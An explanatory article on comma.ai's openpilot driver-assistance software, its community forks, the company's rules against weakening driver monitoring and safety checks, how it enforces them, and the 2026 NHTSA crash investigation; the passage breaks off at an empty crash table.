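# Modified versions of openpilot and comma.ai's rules on changing safety code

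## What is openpilot, and why do people run modified versions?

openpilot is driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, and it runs on the comma device, a small computer with cameras that owners fix to the windscreen themselves. The American company comma.ai develops the software together with volunteers and publishes the source code. Engineers class openpilot as Level 2 driver assistance, which means that the system handles steering and speed but the human must supervise it the whole time and stay ready to take over. Anyone may copy the code, change it and drive with the result. Programmers call a separately maintained copy of this kind a fork. Stock openpilot is the version that comma.ai itself releases.

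On its home page, *make driving chill*, comma.ai reported in October 2026 that more than 30,000 cars carried one of its devices and that they had covered 414,608,396 miles. It listed over 350 compatible models from 27 brands and sold its newest device, the comma four, for $999. The mileage includes miles that people drove by hand. When the total stood at about 100 million, openpilot had driven about 56 percent of them. The fleet is tiny beside Tesla's, but in September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, opened an investigation of the devices and the software (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

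### How openpilot drives a car

Many modern cars accept electronic commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Factory lane keeping and adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and slows for the car in front) depend on this. A control unit sends messages over the CAN bus, the car's internal network, and the steering motor or brakes respond. openpilot sends the same kind of messages through a cable harness that connects the comma device to the car.

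openpilot runs in a loop on the device. Two cameras film the road and a third films the driver. A neural network that comma.ai trained on recordings of its users' drives uses the road images to predict where the car should go and how fast. Control code compares that prediction with what the car is doing and computes how hard to turn the wheel and how much to speed up or slow down. The resulting commands go to the panda, comma.ai's interface between the device and the CAN bus.

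The panda has its own processor, which runs a small program called the safety code that decides which commands may reach the car. This program is kept separate from the rest of openpilot because nobody can read through a neural network and rule out a bad prediction. The safety code is short and written in C, and comma.ai tests it separately. A fork that alters the safety code is therefore a much more serious change than one that alters the look of the screen, even if the person installing them sees little difference.

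The other safeguard is driver monitoring, a camera-based check that warns a distracted or sleeping driver. Many factory systems instead check for a hand on the wheel and issue a warning when they don't detect one. In a January 2026 discussion on the forum Hacker News, several owners said they bought a comma device partly to avoid these "wheel nags". Others said the device kept their car in its lane where the factory system failed, for instance where the painted lines broke off.

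How much openpilot controls depends on the car. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese motoring press profile of comma.ai, it controls steering and speed on some models. On others, it only keeps the car in its lane, and the factory cruise control handles following and braking.

### From the comma one to the MIT licence

comma.ai did not set out to give its software away. George Hotz, a hacker known for breaking the locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, founded the company in 2015 and planned to sell a finished add-on called the comma one. On 27 October 2016 NHTSA sent him a letter and a special order. As Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) recounts, the agency demanded information about the device and warned that it could prohibit the sale if it found a defect. Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day, before it had gone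 on the market. He complained on Twitter that the regulators had opened with threats and made "no attempt at a dialog", and wrote that dealing with them was not worth it.

At the end of November 2016, comma.ai released the software for free on the code-hosting site GitHub under the name openpilot. The company then built a business selling hardware, and it still gives the software away. In the *openpilot Documentation*, comma.ai describes the program as "alpha quality software for research purposes only", adds in capitals that it is not a product, and requires users to cover any legal claims against the company that arise from their use of it.

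comma.ai chose the MIT licence, a few short paragraphs that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that rank among the most permissive terms in common use. Anyone may use, copy, change, publish and sell the code. The one condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text, and the authors give no warranty. Some other open-source licences oblige people who distribute a changed version to publish their changes as well; the MIT licence does not. Nor does it oblige them to ask comma.ai for permission or to leave any safety feature in place. A company can build its own product on the code, as Kommu did with a fork called bukapilot, where the clause on legal claims now protects Kommu instead of comma.ai. What the licence covers is the code, however, and comma.ai's online services are a separate matter.

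Installing a fork takes no special skill. During setup, the owner enters the web address of the software to install, which can be comma.ai's address for stock openpilot or a fork's address. On Hacker News, one commenter complained that comma.ai restricts what people can load onto the device, and others replied in disbelief that they were already running forks. Both sides had a point, because comma.ai lets owners install forks but has written rules about what a fork may change and can block rule-breakers from its servers. Because installation is so easy, drivers who can't read code can run changes they have no way of checking.

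### The main forks

The maintainers of most forks merge comma.ai's new code every few weeks or months and add their own features, so a fork usually shares far more code with stock openpilot than it changes.

Dragonpilot dates from June 2019. A group called dragonpilot-community maintains it and describes it in Chinese on GitHub, and translated menus were an early attraction. The maintainers tune it first for Toyota and Lexus cars, then for Honda and Hyundai, and recommend it only to people who already know openpilot well. Its appeal is a very long settings menu, which lets owners save dashcam video on the device, have a Toyota lock its doors above 25 km/h, or choose among several methods of steering control. Owners can also keep lane centering active when speed control is off, a feature called always-on steering. Some settings go well beyond comfort. One silences every alert, and another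 lets the system run above 95 mph. Older versions also had switches for driver monitoring and data upload.

It is hard to tell how actively dragonpilot is still being developed. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last code change to August 2024, but its data stop that October. GitHub users have continued to bookmark the project, and its "stars" rose from 466 at the time of the index entry to 617 by July 2026.

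sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, began in July 2021 under the GitHub account of a developer called sunnyhaibin, and ecosyste.ms shows 1,930 stars and new code in May 2026. Its best-known feature separates steering from speed control. In stock openpilot, braking switches both off. With sunnypilot, the car can keep steering itself after cruise control has disengaged, according to the project's site, sunnypilot's *The most trusted and beloved ADAS used by thousands* (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). The site also lists automatic lane changes that use the car's blind-spot sensors, a choice between older and newer driving models, and a web service for changing the settings remotely.

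sunnypilot also has driving personalities, which set how closely the car follows the one ahead and how briskly it reacts. The changelog of sunnypilot (2024) lists them in June 2023 under the names Stock, Aggressive and Maniac. Stock openpilot had its own version within weeks, so the fork and comma.ai were not at odds over this feature. The number of supported cars matters less, since sunnypilot's maintainers count about 350 models, much the same as comma.ai, though volunteers have added a few Hyundai and Kia models that left the factory without adaptive cruise control.

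The maintainers say that sunnypilot complies with comma.ai's safety policy "as accurately as possible", which allows for some deviation. The developer of a small Korean fork, stonerains, also separates steering from cruise control, and explicitly tells users that doing so violates comma.ai's policy. Other people build on sunnypilot. The BluePilot team, for example, develops and tests features for Ford cars before submitting them to sunnypilot.

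FrogAi's *FrogPilot* is the most playful and openly experimental of the larger forks. Its developer describes it as frog-themed and shaped by its users, and tells them to use it "with caution". In 2026 people could install a main version, a beta version ("Expect bugs!") or a testing version ("Breaks often!"). FrogPilot also offers always-on steering, which keeps lane centering on when the driver presses the accelerator or brake, as long as cruise control is switched on. Another function uses the predictable standard mode for steady motorway driving and switches to comma.ai's "experimental mode" for bends, slower traffic and likely stops. In experimental mode, the neural network also sets the speed and tries to stop at red lights. FrogPilot can adopt the speed limit from map data, with an optional offset for driving a little faster, and can show the predicted path as a rainbow in the style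 of the video game Mario Kart. It also appears to have been running in a Toyota whose crash in Louisiana killed two people in February 2026, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

Smaller forks serve narrower groups. Apilot, a Korean fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, slows for speed cameras and stops at traffic lights. Its developer warns that comma.ai bans devices that upload data while running it. The developer has since built CarrotPilot, which combines those driving functions with parts of FrogPilot. legacypilot kept two discontinued comma.ai devices, the EON and the comma two, working. By July 2024 its developer, eFiniLan, had archived the project.

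### Why owners choose a fork

Judging by the feature lists, the most common reason people run modified versions is to get features that comma.ai has declined to put into stock openpilot. Always-on steering is the clearest example. On a winding road or in dense traffic, a driver may want to work the pedals without losing steering assistance at every touch of the brake. Others care about how the ride feels. One user quoted on sunnypilot's site gets carsick easily and spends most of his effort on making acceleration and braking smoother. Another says the system has made him a better driver, but sunnypilot chose which users to quote, so his testimonial can't show whether the same is true of others.

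Some people run modified versions because comma.ai does not support their car. In *Endowing a Chevy Bolt with Self-Driving Capabilities Using an Openpilot-Derived System*, Haupt describes installing a fork on an electric Chevrolet using a home-built pedal interceptor, a circuit that lets the software operate the accelerator. A Hacker News commenter with a 2017 Bolt wanted the same result but would not make that modification to a car he drives his family in.

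Some people also run modified versions to keep using old hardware. comma.ai stopped supporting the EON with version 0.7.9 of openpilot and the comma two with version 0.8.13.1. It has also dropped support for several accessories, including its own pedal interceptor, and each time sunnypilot's maintainers announced that they would continue it. Owners can therefore keep using equipment that still works, but its software becomes outdated. In legacypilot, the driving model stayed at version 0.8.16 and the driver-monitoring model at 0.8.13, so users did not get later improvements to the model that checks whether they are awake.

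Some people also run forks for privacy. By default, stock openpilot sends comma.ai video from the road-facing cameras, the car's location and its CAN bus traffic, and users grant the company a perpetual right to the data. It logs footage of the driver only if the driver opts in. Dragonpilot lets owners send their data to a different server or to none. Comma.ai tells users of stock openpilot that they are free to disable data collection too, which weakens the privacy argument for a fork. A fork can also share data that stock openpilot doesn't. Dragonpilot sends crash logs to its own maintainers, and its map function, if switched on, uploads the car's route to the public map project OpenStreetMap, where everyone can see it.

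Some people simply want to decide what software runs in a car they own. *We Are Alarmed to Learn That People Are Installing DIY Self-Driving “Mods”* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Tesla owner, Mike LaBarbera, who let his subscription to Tesla's driving software lapse, installed a comma four with sunnypilot and posted a video of the car driving. He wrote that he was "no longer renting a closed system". The writer Cairo Smith replied that people should not be free to run whatever software they like on a self-driving car, and the reply got more likes than the video.

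## Which changes does comma.ai forbid, and why those?

comma.ai forbids forks to weaken driver monitoring or the checks against excessive steering, acceleration and braking. It allows changes to the safety code on certain conditions, and it leaves developers free to change nearly everything else. The company explained its thinking in a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, after people kept asking whether their modifications broke the rules. The post starts from three principles. The driver must be paying attention at all times. The driver must be able to take back manual control immediately. And the car must not change its path so fast that the driver has no time to react.

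### How the driver takes back control

The panda is meant to let the driver take over immediately. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma.ai's code library for communicating with cars, a panda that has just powered up sends nothing on the CAN bus until the software selects a safety mode, which contains the rules for a particular make of car. A developer mode lets every message through, but comma.ai disables it in its releases, so anyone who wants it has to build and install their own version.

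Within a safety mode, a variable called "controls_allowed" determines whether steering and speed commands can pass through the panda. The panda sets it to true when the driver turns on cruise control and to false when the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake.

Suppose the neural network misidentifies a motorway exit as the driver's lane, and the control code keeps commanding more steering to the right. The driver touches the brake. The panda detects the brake signal from the car, switches "controls_allowed" off and blocks further steering commands from reaching the steering motor, even if the device keeps sending them. This works even if the faulty software doesn't register that the driver has braked.

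This only works if the checks are in the panda. In a forum thread called *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, the developer of a Ford fork, who had received a legal letter from comma.ai, explained that the fork's panda code checked only whether a message had the right identification number. The limits on steering angle were in the ordinary openpilot code on the device, and the developer was still working on moving them. Another member objected that this removed the emergency stop, since pressing the brake is supposed to cut off the software even when the software has a bug. The objection is a good one, because a limit that runs on the device can fail along with the program it is supposed to limit.

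comma.ai has been less strict about the accelerator. When it wrote the post, stock openpilot disengaged whenever the driver pressed either pedal, but the panda had an optional flag that let the driver accelerate with the system engaged, because General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot both permit this. Many forks offered the option, often by simply deleting the two lines of code that caused the disengagement. In 2022 comma.ai added the option to stock openpilot. It also added a check to the panda that blocks speed commands for as long as the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

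### How hard the car may steer

Braking is little help if the car leaves its lane before the driver can reach the pedal. So comma.ai calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient" and also limits the commands openpilot can send to the car.

The carmaker provides the first layer of protection by limiting how much force the steering motor applies in response to driver-assistance messages. comma.ai tells fork developers to use only these messages and to stay within the factory system's range. Many motors also accept much stronger commands for self-parking, and software can misuse these at speed by sending the motor a false, very low speed. comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, and the engineer who described the test thought the car was going to flip.

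The panda adds a second layer. *Safety*, the page of openpilot's documentation that also contains the fork rules, bases the limits on two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. For steering, comma.ai translates them into a single figure of 0.9 seconds, the time the car takes to move one metre off its path at the maximum permitted command.

A simplified calculation, which is not comma.ai's own, shows how strong that is. At a constant sideways acceleration a, the car moves a distance d = ½at² in time t, so a = 2d/t². With d = 1 metre and t = 0.9 seconds, a is about 2.5 m/s², or a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Real steering takes a moment to build up, so the peak could be higher. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. In the worst case, it would cross the line in a little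 under 0.9 seconds, travelling about 26 metres in that time at 108 km/h. A driver watching the road with hands near the wheel has a fair chance of correcting this in time, but a driver reading a text message does not.

The safe steering angle depends on speed. For a given angle of the front wheels, sideways acceleration rises with the square of the speed, so an angle that is harmless in a car park would make a car swerve violently on a motorway. In its notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, released in June 2025, comma.ai described a new scheme for Tesla cars that keeps the maximum sideways acceleration and the maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) constant at all speeds. The company planned to extend the scheme to Ford, Nissan and recent Toyota RAV4 models. It also limits pedal commands, and in 2018 it capped acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s².

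### Why developers may change the neural network

comma.ai concludes from this design that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, or on anything else that runs on the device. Functional safety is the car industry's term for protection against malfunctioning electronics. If a new driving model produces nonsense, the panda still limits the steering and the brake still cuts it off. In the post, comma.ai therefore invites people to "mess with models, UI, tuning, controls, device hardware, or sensors". It adds that in a Level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option. The driver may never count on the car to act, only on it not to jerk the wheel or carry on after the brake.

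The argument has a gap, because driver monitoring also runs on the device and uses its own neural network. comma.ai tells developers not to change driver monitoring in the same paragraph where it says that nothing on the device matters for functional safety. That claim holds for takeover and the steering limits but not for attention, since the panda cannot detect whether the driver is awake.

The limits also don't help when the car does too little. A car that fails to slow for a stopped lorry stays within all of them. comma.ai relies on the driver to catch such mistakes, but the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. People who supervise a capable system stop watching for errors because errors are rare, and a drive can go from fine to fatal within seconds. The essay argues that telling drivers to pay attention won't fix this, so the system has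 to make sure they do. If that is right, even a better driving model, which comma.ai's rules treat as harmless, could make drivers less attentive, and driver monitoring would be the most important thing for a fork to leave intact.

### The rules for forks

Under the fork rules in *Safety*, as of August 2026, a fork must not "disable or nerf" driver monitoring. "Nerf" is gamers' slang for weaken, and the older post explains that making the monitoring less strict counts. When that post was written, stock openpilot used both a camera and a check for hands on the wheel, and comma.ai accepted forks that kept only one of them, "as long as Tesla does". The current rules contain no such exception.

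comma.ai also forbids forks from disabling or weakening "excessive actuation checks". It doesn't define the phrase on the page. Actuation means operating the steering, throttle or brakes, so these checks probably detect when a car steers, accelerates or brakes harder than it should. comma.ai lists them separately from the safety code, which suggests that the rule also protects checks in other parts of openpilot.

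Developers may change the safety code in the opendbc/safety folder on two conditions. First, a fork with any change to that code, even one that makes the limits stricter, may not use the openpilot trademark. Second, the fork must keep and pass comma.ai's full set of safety tests, and its developers must write new tests for whatever they have changed.

The testing condition is the more demanding of the two. comma.ai runs separate tests for each supported variant of each car. A test can simulate pressing the brake, send a steering command and check that the safety code blocks it. Other tools check the code against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing reliable software in C, and comma.ai requires every line of the safety code to run in at least one test. Code can meet that requirement and still be dangerous, because a developer who adds a dangerous feature can write a test confirming that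 it works as intended. The protection comes from comma.ai's own tests, provided that the fork's developers leave them unchanged.

If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai threatens to ban the fork's developers and users from the company's servers. comma.ai also "strongly discourages" the use of forks whose safety code is missing or inadequate.

The conditions differ clearly from the older post, in which comma.ai simply told developers to leave the panda code alone. That post has no date, but it mentions the discontinued EON and predates the accelerator option of 2022. The current wording must be later than September 2024, because the description of *opendbc* listed no safety folder then. By June 2025 comma.ai was changing the steering limits in *opendbc*, and *Welcome to panda*, the current introduction to the panda's code, states that the rules for each car now come from there.

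comma.ai does not say why it relaxed the rule. One likely reason is that the old version was impossible for some volunteers to follow. Most support for new cars comes from the community, and someone who adds a new make has to write safety code for it. Under the current rules they can do so, and the tests give comma.ai something definite to hold them to.

### Sorting six changes

The table applies the principles and the current rules to six changes that a fork might make.

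| Change | What it alters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new driving model | Neural network on the device | Allowed |
| A new screen layout | Display | Allowed |
| Softer steering | Control code on the device | Allowed |
| Always-on steering | Safety code | Conditional, and disputed |
| Longer delays before distraction warnings | Driver monitoring | Forbidden |
| Speed control that survives braking | Safety code | Forbidden |

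Some of these results depend on how the developer makes the change. A new screen layout would weaken driver monitoring, which comma.ai forbids, if it hid the distraction warnings. Softer steering is just tuning as long as the commands stay within the existing limits. FrogAi advertises increased steering torque on selected cars, and if that involves raising a limit in the safety code, the trademark and testing conditions apply.

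Forks may not keep speed control on when the driver brakes, because comma.ai requires that braking return control to the driver. Its list for forks doesn't name this change, but the same page sets out the requirement as one of openpilot's two main safety requirements. A milder variant turns speed control back on when the driver releases the brake. Apilot, the forerunner of CarrotPilot, had settings that could do this above a chosen speed or when the car in front was far enough away. Apilot's developer reported that comma.ai had put the fork on a list of unsafe ones, and guessed that the reasons were its changes to driver monitoring and "various convenience options".

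### The dispute over always-on steering

sunnypilot's maintainers have published their own version of the policy. In sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, they state that all official versions of the fork "strictly adhere" to comma.ai's rules. They then rule out weaker driver monitoring, speed control that stays on when the driver brakes, and speed control that returns by itself when the driver releases the pedal. One more item, which is awkwardly worded, seems to forbid leaving the system engaged after the driver turns off the car's main cruise switch. The list does not restrict steering after braking at all. The Ford fork's code page, BluePilot's *alan-polk/openpilot*, repeats the list and puts "LONGITUDINAL CONTROL", the engineers' term for control of speed, in capitals.

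On this reading, braking returns control of the speed to the driver, and steering is a separate matter. This view has some merit. The driver can still overpower the steering by turning the wheel, and in 2018 comma.ai required that this take less than 3 newton metres of extra torque, which is a light pull. Losing steering assistance while braking into a bend can also be an unpleasant surprise.

comma.ai's texts are hard to square with this reading, however. According to *Safety*, the driver must be able to retake manual control "of the vehicle" by stepping on the brake or pressing cancel, and a vehicle that is still steering itself is not fully under manual control. The older post is more explicit. The brake must always switch off "controls_allowed", and in comma.ai's design that variable governs steering commands as well as speed. The developer of the stonerains fork reads the policy this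 way too.

Some carmakers also make the brake switch off the whole system. *Deactivating Pilot Assist*, a page of Volvo Cars' owner's manual, explains that braking ends both the steering assistance and the control of speed and distance. A driver who brakes in an emergency therefore doesn't have to work out which half of the system is still running. On a forum for owners of Rivian electric cars, risingphoenix found it "disconcerting" that sunnypilot by default kept steering after the driver braked, and complained that there was hardly any way to shut it off. Another owner replied that the behaviour was a setting, but this helps only drivers who know about the setting before they need it.

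FrogPilot offers a partial compromise. The fork's developers added an option in May 2024 that pauses steering when the driver brakes below a chosen speed, according to the FrogPilot Wiki's *Always On Lateral*. Above that speed, the car keeps steering while the driver brakes.

The current fork rules do not repeat comma.ai's brake requirement or mention always-on steering by name. A developer can therefore claim that the feature is an ordinary change to the safety code, which is acceptable if the fork gives up the trademark and passes the tests. If one of comma.ai's tests checks that the panda blocks steering after braking, a fork with always-on steering can pass only by altering that test, which would mean it has not preserved the suite. But a developer could also leave "controls_allowed" untouched and add a second switch for steering alone. A test that checked only the original switch would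 still pass, even though the brake no longer stopped the steering.

The principle is much clearer than the list. If the brake must return control of the whole vehicle, always-on steering breaks the rule, regardless of test results. comma.ai has relaxed its position on a pedal before, when it adopted the forks' accelerator option, but in that case it could cite General Motors and Tesla as precedents, and it kept the brake as the one pedal that always ends openpilot's control.

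## How does comma.ai enforce rules on code it has given away?

comma.ai can't use copyright law to stop people from changing openpilot, so it relies on what it still controls, which is its servers, its community on the chat platform Discord and its trademarks.

*Killjoy DMCA* (Mitchell, 2018) advises programmers to write first to anyone who breaks their open-source licence, and to assume an honest mistake. If that fails, they can have the copy taken offline under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. This doesn't help comma.ai against a dangerous fork, because a developer who deletes driver monitoring can still meet the MIT licence's only condition by keeping the copyright notice and licence text.

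comma.ai could put future versions under stricter terms, but developers could go on building from the last version under the MIT licence. A licence that forbade particular changes also wouldn't count as open source under the usual definition, which requires freedom to modify the code.

### What a server ban takes away

By default, a comma device uploads road video, location, CAN bus traffic, motion and temperature readings, crash reports and operating system logs. In its introduction to the code, *openpilot*, comma.ai says it uses the data to train better models and improve the software "for everyone". The device records sound and video of the driver only if the owner opts in. In an older version of the introduction, which Apilot's developer copied, comma.ai said openpilot did not record the microphone at all.

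Owners may switch data collection off, but in *How to contribute*, comma.ai asks them to connect the device to Wi-Fi regularly so that the company can collect training data. It also asks them to consider sharing cabin video to improve the driver monitoring model.

Owners who upload their drives can watch them in an app called comma connect. comma.ai keeps the recordings for three days, or for a year if the owner subscribes. The subscription, which has cost $24 a month in the US, also includes navigation and live tracking of the car.

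A server ban presumably cuts the owner off from all of this, although *Safety* doesn't list the consequences. The car should drive as before, since openpilot runs on the device and works with uploads turned off. Fork users can also still get updates, because these come from the fork's developers. FrogAi, for instance, distributes FrogPilot from its own web address. A ban therefore doesn't make a dangerous fork, such as one with weakened driver monitoring, any safer.

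comma.ai also has something to offer forks that cooperate. By mid-2025 it had set guidelines for maintainers who wanted their users' drives to count towards training. sunnypilot was the first fork to qualify, and hundreds of its users had contributed data. Maintainers have a reason to want this, since a model that has learned from their users' cars may drive those cars better. The decision also bears on the dispute over always-on steering. comma.ai accepted sunnypilot's data even though the fork can keep steering after the driver brakes, so it seems to tolerate the feature in practice, whatever its principles imply.

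### Discord and the list of unsafe forks

The wording of comma.ai's Discord rules on unsafe forks does not appear to be public. In *Safety*, comma.ai threatens to ban offenders from "comma.ai servers". Discord calls each of its communities a server, so the ban might also cover comma.ai's Discord, but the phrase more naturally refers to the company's online services.

comma.ai does keep forks at some distance on Discord. They have their own channel, #custom-forks, and in the rest of the community people can get help only with stock openpilot. The company's support staff don't help owners who are running a fork. Someone whose device misbehaves is expected to install stock openpilot first and see whether the fault persists.

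sunnypilot's maintainers apply the same policy in their own community. They warn that a violation will get both the fork and the device banned from "both comma.ai and sunnypilot channels". They don't say whether "channels" means chat, online services or both. Either way, a developer who copies sunnypilot and weakens its driver monitoring risks losing contact with the people who know that code best.

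The Apilot developer's warnings about comma.ai's bans and its list of unsafe forks are on the fork's code page, which dates from August 2023 or later. The developer tells owners who have doubts to install stock openpilot or a fork that comma.ai recommends, which suggests that the company also approved some forks.

In English, the developer warns that uploading data gets a device banned. In Korean, the developer writes that connecting to comma connect is enough, and that a connected device won't upload anyway. The Korean warning also attributes the ban to the changes to the panda code instead of driver monitoring and convenience options. comma.ai was probably still telling developers to leave the panda code alone, so the changes would have been enough to break the rules.

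Some of the convenience options are also hard to reconcile with comma.ai's principles. One setting automatically engages the system the first time the car is in Drive with the seat belt fastened. Another turns on cruise control when the driver presses the accelerator past 60 percent. The panda relies on the driver's decision to turn on cruise control, and these settings make that decision much less deliberate.

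The developer calls the English explanation only "likely", so comma.ai may never have given a reason. If it didn't, the developer had to guess what to fix. Owners were worse off, because they could lose their access over code that most of them couldn't read.

### The letter to phoenixpilot's developer

comma.ai went further with phoenixpilot, a fork for Ford vehicles. Its developer, who goes by roxasthenobody98, posted a cease-and-desist letter (a lawyer's demand to stop doing something) in the forum thread *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*. The text of the letter rests on the developer's word, and the posted copy has no date. The best clue comes from roxasthenobody98, in *OpenPilot*, a thread on a forum for owners of Ford's F-150 pickup. On 26 November 2020 the developer was answering the same safety objection there, so the letter probably dates from around that time.

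The dispute was about how phoenixpilot steered. According to a supporter, Ford's steering system stopped accepting openpilot's commands after ten seconds. phoenixpilot avoided this by using a function that Ford intended only for parking. On the F-150 forum, the developer described the objection as a fear that the steering motor could apply unlimited force. The developer replied that the motor had never exceeded 4 newton metres in tests, that a driver could overpower it with the same torque, and that the software limited both the steering angle and how fast it changed.

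These figures are the developer's own, and even if they are right, they don't settle whether the change was safe. A pull of 4 newton metres is more than comma.ai's 2018 limit of 3. Four days after giving the figures, roxasthenobody98 wrote: "It's already safe, I just need to fine tune the angle limits." But the parking function allowed any steering angle at any speed, so safety depended on the software's limits, which were not yet in the panda.

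In the letter, comma.ai's lawyers wrote that the company had already told the developer that the method was unsafe and unauthorised. They also accused the developer of discussing the changes in public and "potentially offering to sell related services". They quoted comma.ai's terms of service, under which people use openpilot at their own risk and the company accepts no liability if they modify it. They asked the developer "in the strongest possible terms" to stop using openpilot this way and stop sharing the method. They warned that comma.ai would "pursue all available remedies" if anyone came to harm.

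The lawyers used firmer language about the trademarks than about the steering. They "recommended" and "requested" that the developer stop the unsafe steering, but "demanded" an end to the use of the names comma and openpilot. This fits comma.ai's legal position, since it had licensed the code to everyone but kept the rights to its brand. The lawyers did not claim in the posted text that the developer had broken the MIT licence.

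The developer removed the trademarks, kept the code online and called the letter a "thinly veiled threat". Trademark law is a poor way to make a car safer, because renaming a fork doesn't change how it steers. It can make drivers less likely to mistake the fork for comma.ai's own work, though US trademark law generally lets a developer say truthfully that a fork is based on openpilot.

Two of the developer's supporters made further accusations in the thread. One wrote that Hotz had insulted the developer, banned them from the Discord community and blacklisted the fork. The other, who had started a discussion of the letter on comma.ai's forum, reported that someone there told the developer to comply and contribute to stock openpilot instead, and that the discussion was then deleted.

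It is unclear whether the letter affected phoenixpilot's development. In June 2022, F-150 owners were still waiting to try it. The following April, another developer, zorrobyte (2023), announced plans to take on the project in *OpenPilot*. zorrobyte had worked on openpilot's Tesla support and found it odd that people frowned on Ford's parking commands when comma.ai supported a Tesla method that was "more 'dangerous'".

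roxasthenobody98 had said that contributing to stock openpilot was pointless because comma.ai considered the method "egregiously unsafe" and would never support Fords. The prediction was wrong. comma.ai later added several Ford models and eventually newer versions of the F-150, for which it wrote a safety check that limits how sharply the vehicle may turn at a given speed.

### What does an open-source licence entitle people to?

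The developer's defenders argued that comma.ai had no business telling anyone what to do with the code, because the company had published it under the MIT licence and the developer had followed the licence. One of them wrote in *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code* that if comma.ai didn't want people to fork openpilot, it should change the licence. The same person compared comma.ai to Apple and the tractor maker John Deere, which right-to-repair campaigners accuse of using safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

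The developer's main critic in the thread agreed about the licence, writing that comma.ai "can't tell you what to do with the code". But the critic objected that the developer, roxasthenobody98, claimed to be doing everything possible to make phoenixpilot safe while having disabled the panda's brake check, which was simple and could have stayed. The developer replied that the panda's safety code had to wait until the steering worked. The critic didn't accept this and thought comma.ai understandably wanted as much distance as possible in case of an accident. Another participant added that any crash involving openpilot would probably hurt comma.ai's reputation, whoever had written the code.

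Both sides were largely right, because they were arguing about different things. The licence gives people the right to copy and change the code. comma.ai can still refuse them the use of its servers, chat community and name without taking away that right. The company may well have wanted to protect its sales, but that motive doesn't change what it can refuse or whether the brake check was needed.

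The letter is harder to defend than a ban because a hobbyist without a lawyer might easily have concluded from it that changing the code was itself unlawful. The lawyers combined a trademark demand they could probably enforce with a request about the code that they probably couldn't, and they warned of legal action.

*Safety* doesn't explain why comma.ai bans users as well as developers. The threat probably discourages people from installing a forbidden fork, provided they know about it. But an owner who has paid for the device and perhaps a subscription can lose the services over someone else's decision. Unsafe software also endangers everyone else on the road, which one defender in the forum thread overlooked when arguing that adults should be free to run it at their own risk.

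### Forks that comma.ai can't reach

A server ban can only affect people who use comma.ai's servers. If a device never connects, the company may never learn which software it runs. Owners can easily turn off uploads, and they have ordinary reasons to do so, such as privacy. The FrogPilot (2025) release notes for August mention a setting called "Disable Data Uploads". Older versions of dragonpilot let owners turn off driver monitoring and the reporting together.

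Owners can also replace comma.ai's services with others. RetroPilot is an independent substitute for the company's servers, with a website where owners can view and download their drives. People can run it themselves or use a hosted version. It includes a modified copy of cabana, comma.ai's program for analysing drives. A newer project, *connect killer*, replaces comma connect and runs on servers from Konik, a company that sells devices much like the comma 3X. The project's instructions cover both comma devices and clones, and owners don't need to unpair their device from comma connect first.

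Using such a server no longer takes much technical skill if the fork supports it. In June 2025, FrogPilot (2025) added a setting to use Konik's server instead of comma.ai's. sunnypilot also has its own online service, sunnylink. Losing access to comma.ai's servers therefore matters less to an owner than it used to, whether or not either project is trying to evade bans.

comma.ai's penalties therefore work best on people who want to stay on good terms with the company. Someone who wants to drive without driver monitoring has every reason to disconnect, and comma.ai then also loses the recordings that could show what the fork was doing. Clones are even further out of reach. One Ford owner reported that at least one seller offers copies of the comma device with no driver-facing camera at all, running a version of sunnypilot with the safety code commented out. A buyer of one of these may never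 have had a comma.ai account to lose.

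## What do the crashes show, and who should answer for modified software?

NHTSA opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026. It covers openpilot and the comma three, 3X and four, an estimated 30,000 devices. In a preliminary evaluation, the agency gathers crash reports and technical data and decides whether a defect is likely enough to justify further investigation. It can then close the case or continue, and it may eventually seek a recall.

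Five cars with comma devices ran into slow or stopped vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of 11 others. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* gives 14 injured because it includes the dead. According to Lambert, NHTSA learned of the crashes from mandatory company reports, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with the police. The agency's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

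NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five. A device can also be on without controlling the car. Castillo (2026) told Rivian owners in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* that the agency also wants to know whether the drivers were running forks.

### The five crashes

The best-documented crash happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. According to state police, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty, marked Gonzales police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. IT之家 notes that this account seems to match an entry in NHTSA's database. comma.ai reported to NHTSA that the device "appears to have been running 3rd party" software, which IT之家 identifies as FrogPilot.

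汽车商业评论 describes two more crashes. In Missouri in September 2025, a Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it at about 82 mph. According to a police report and court papers cited by Honda, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. Near Mona, Utah, in July 2026, a Toyota Corolla hit a stationary saloon at about 56 mph.

| Crash | Car | What it hit | Harm | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
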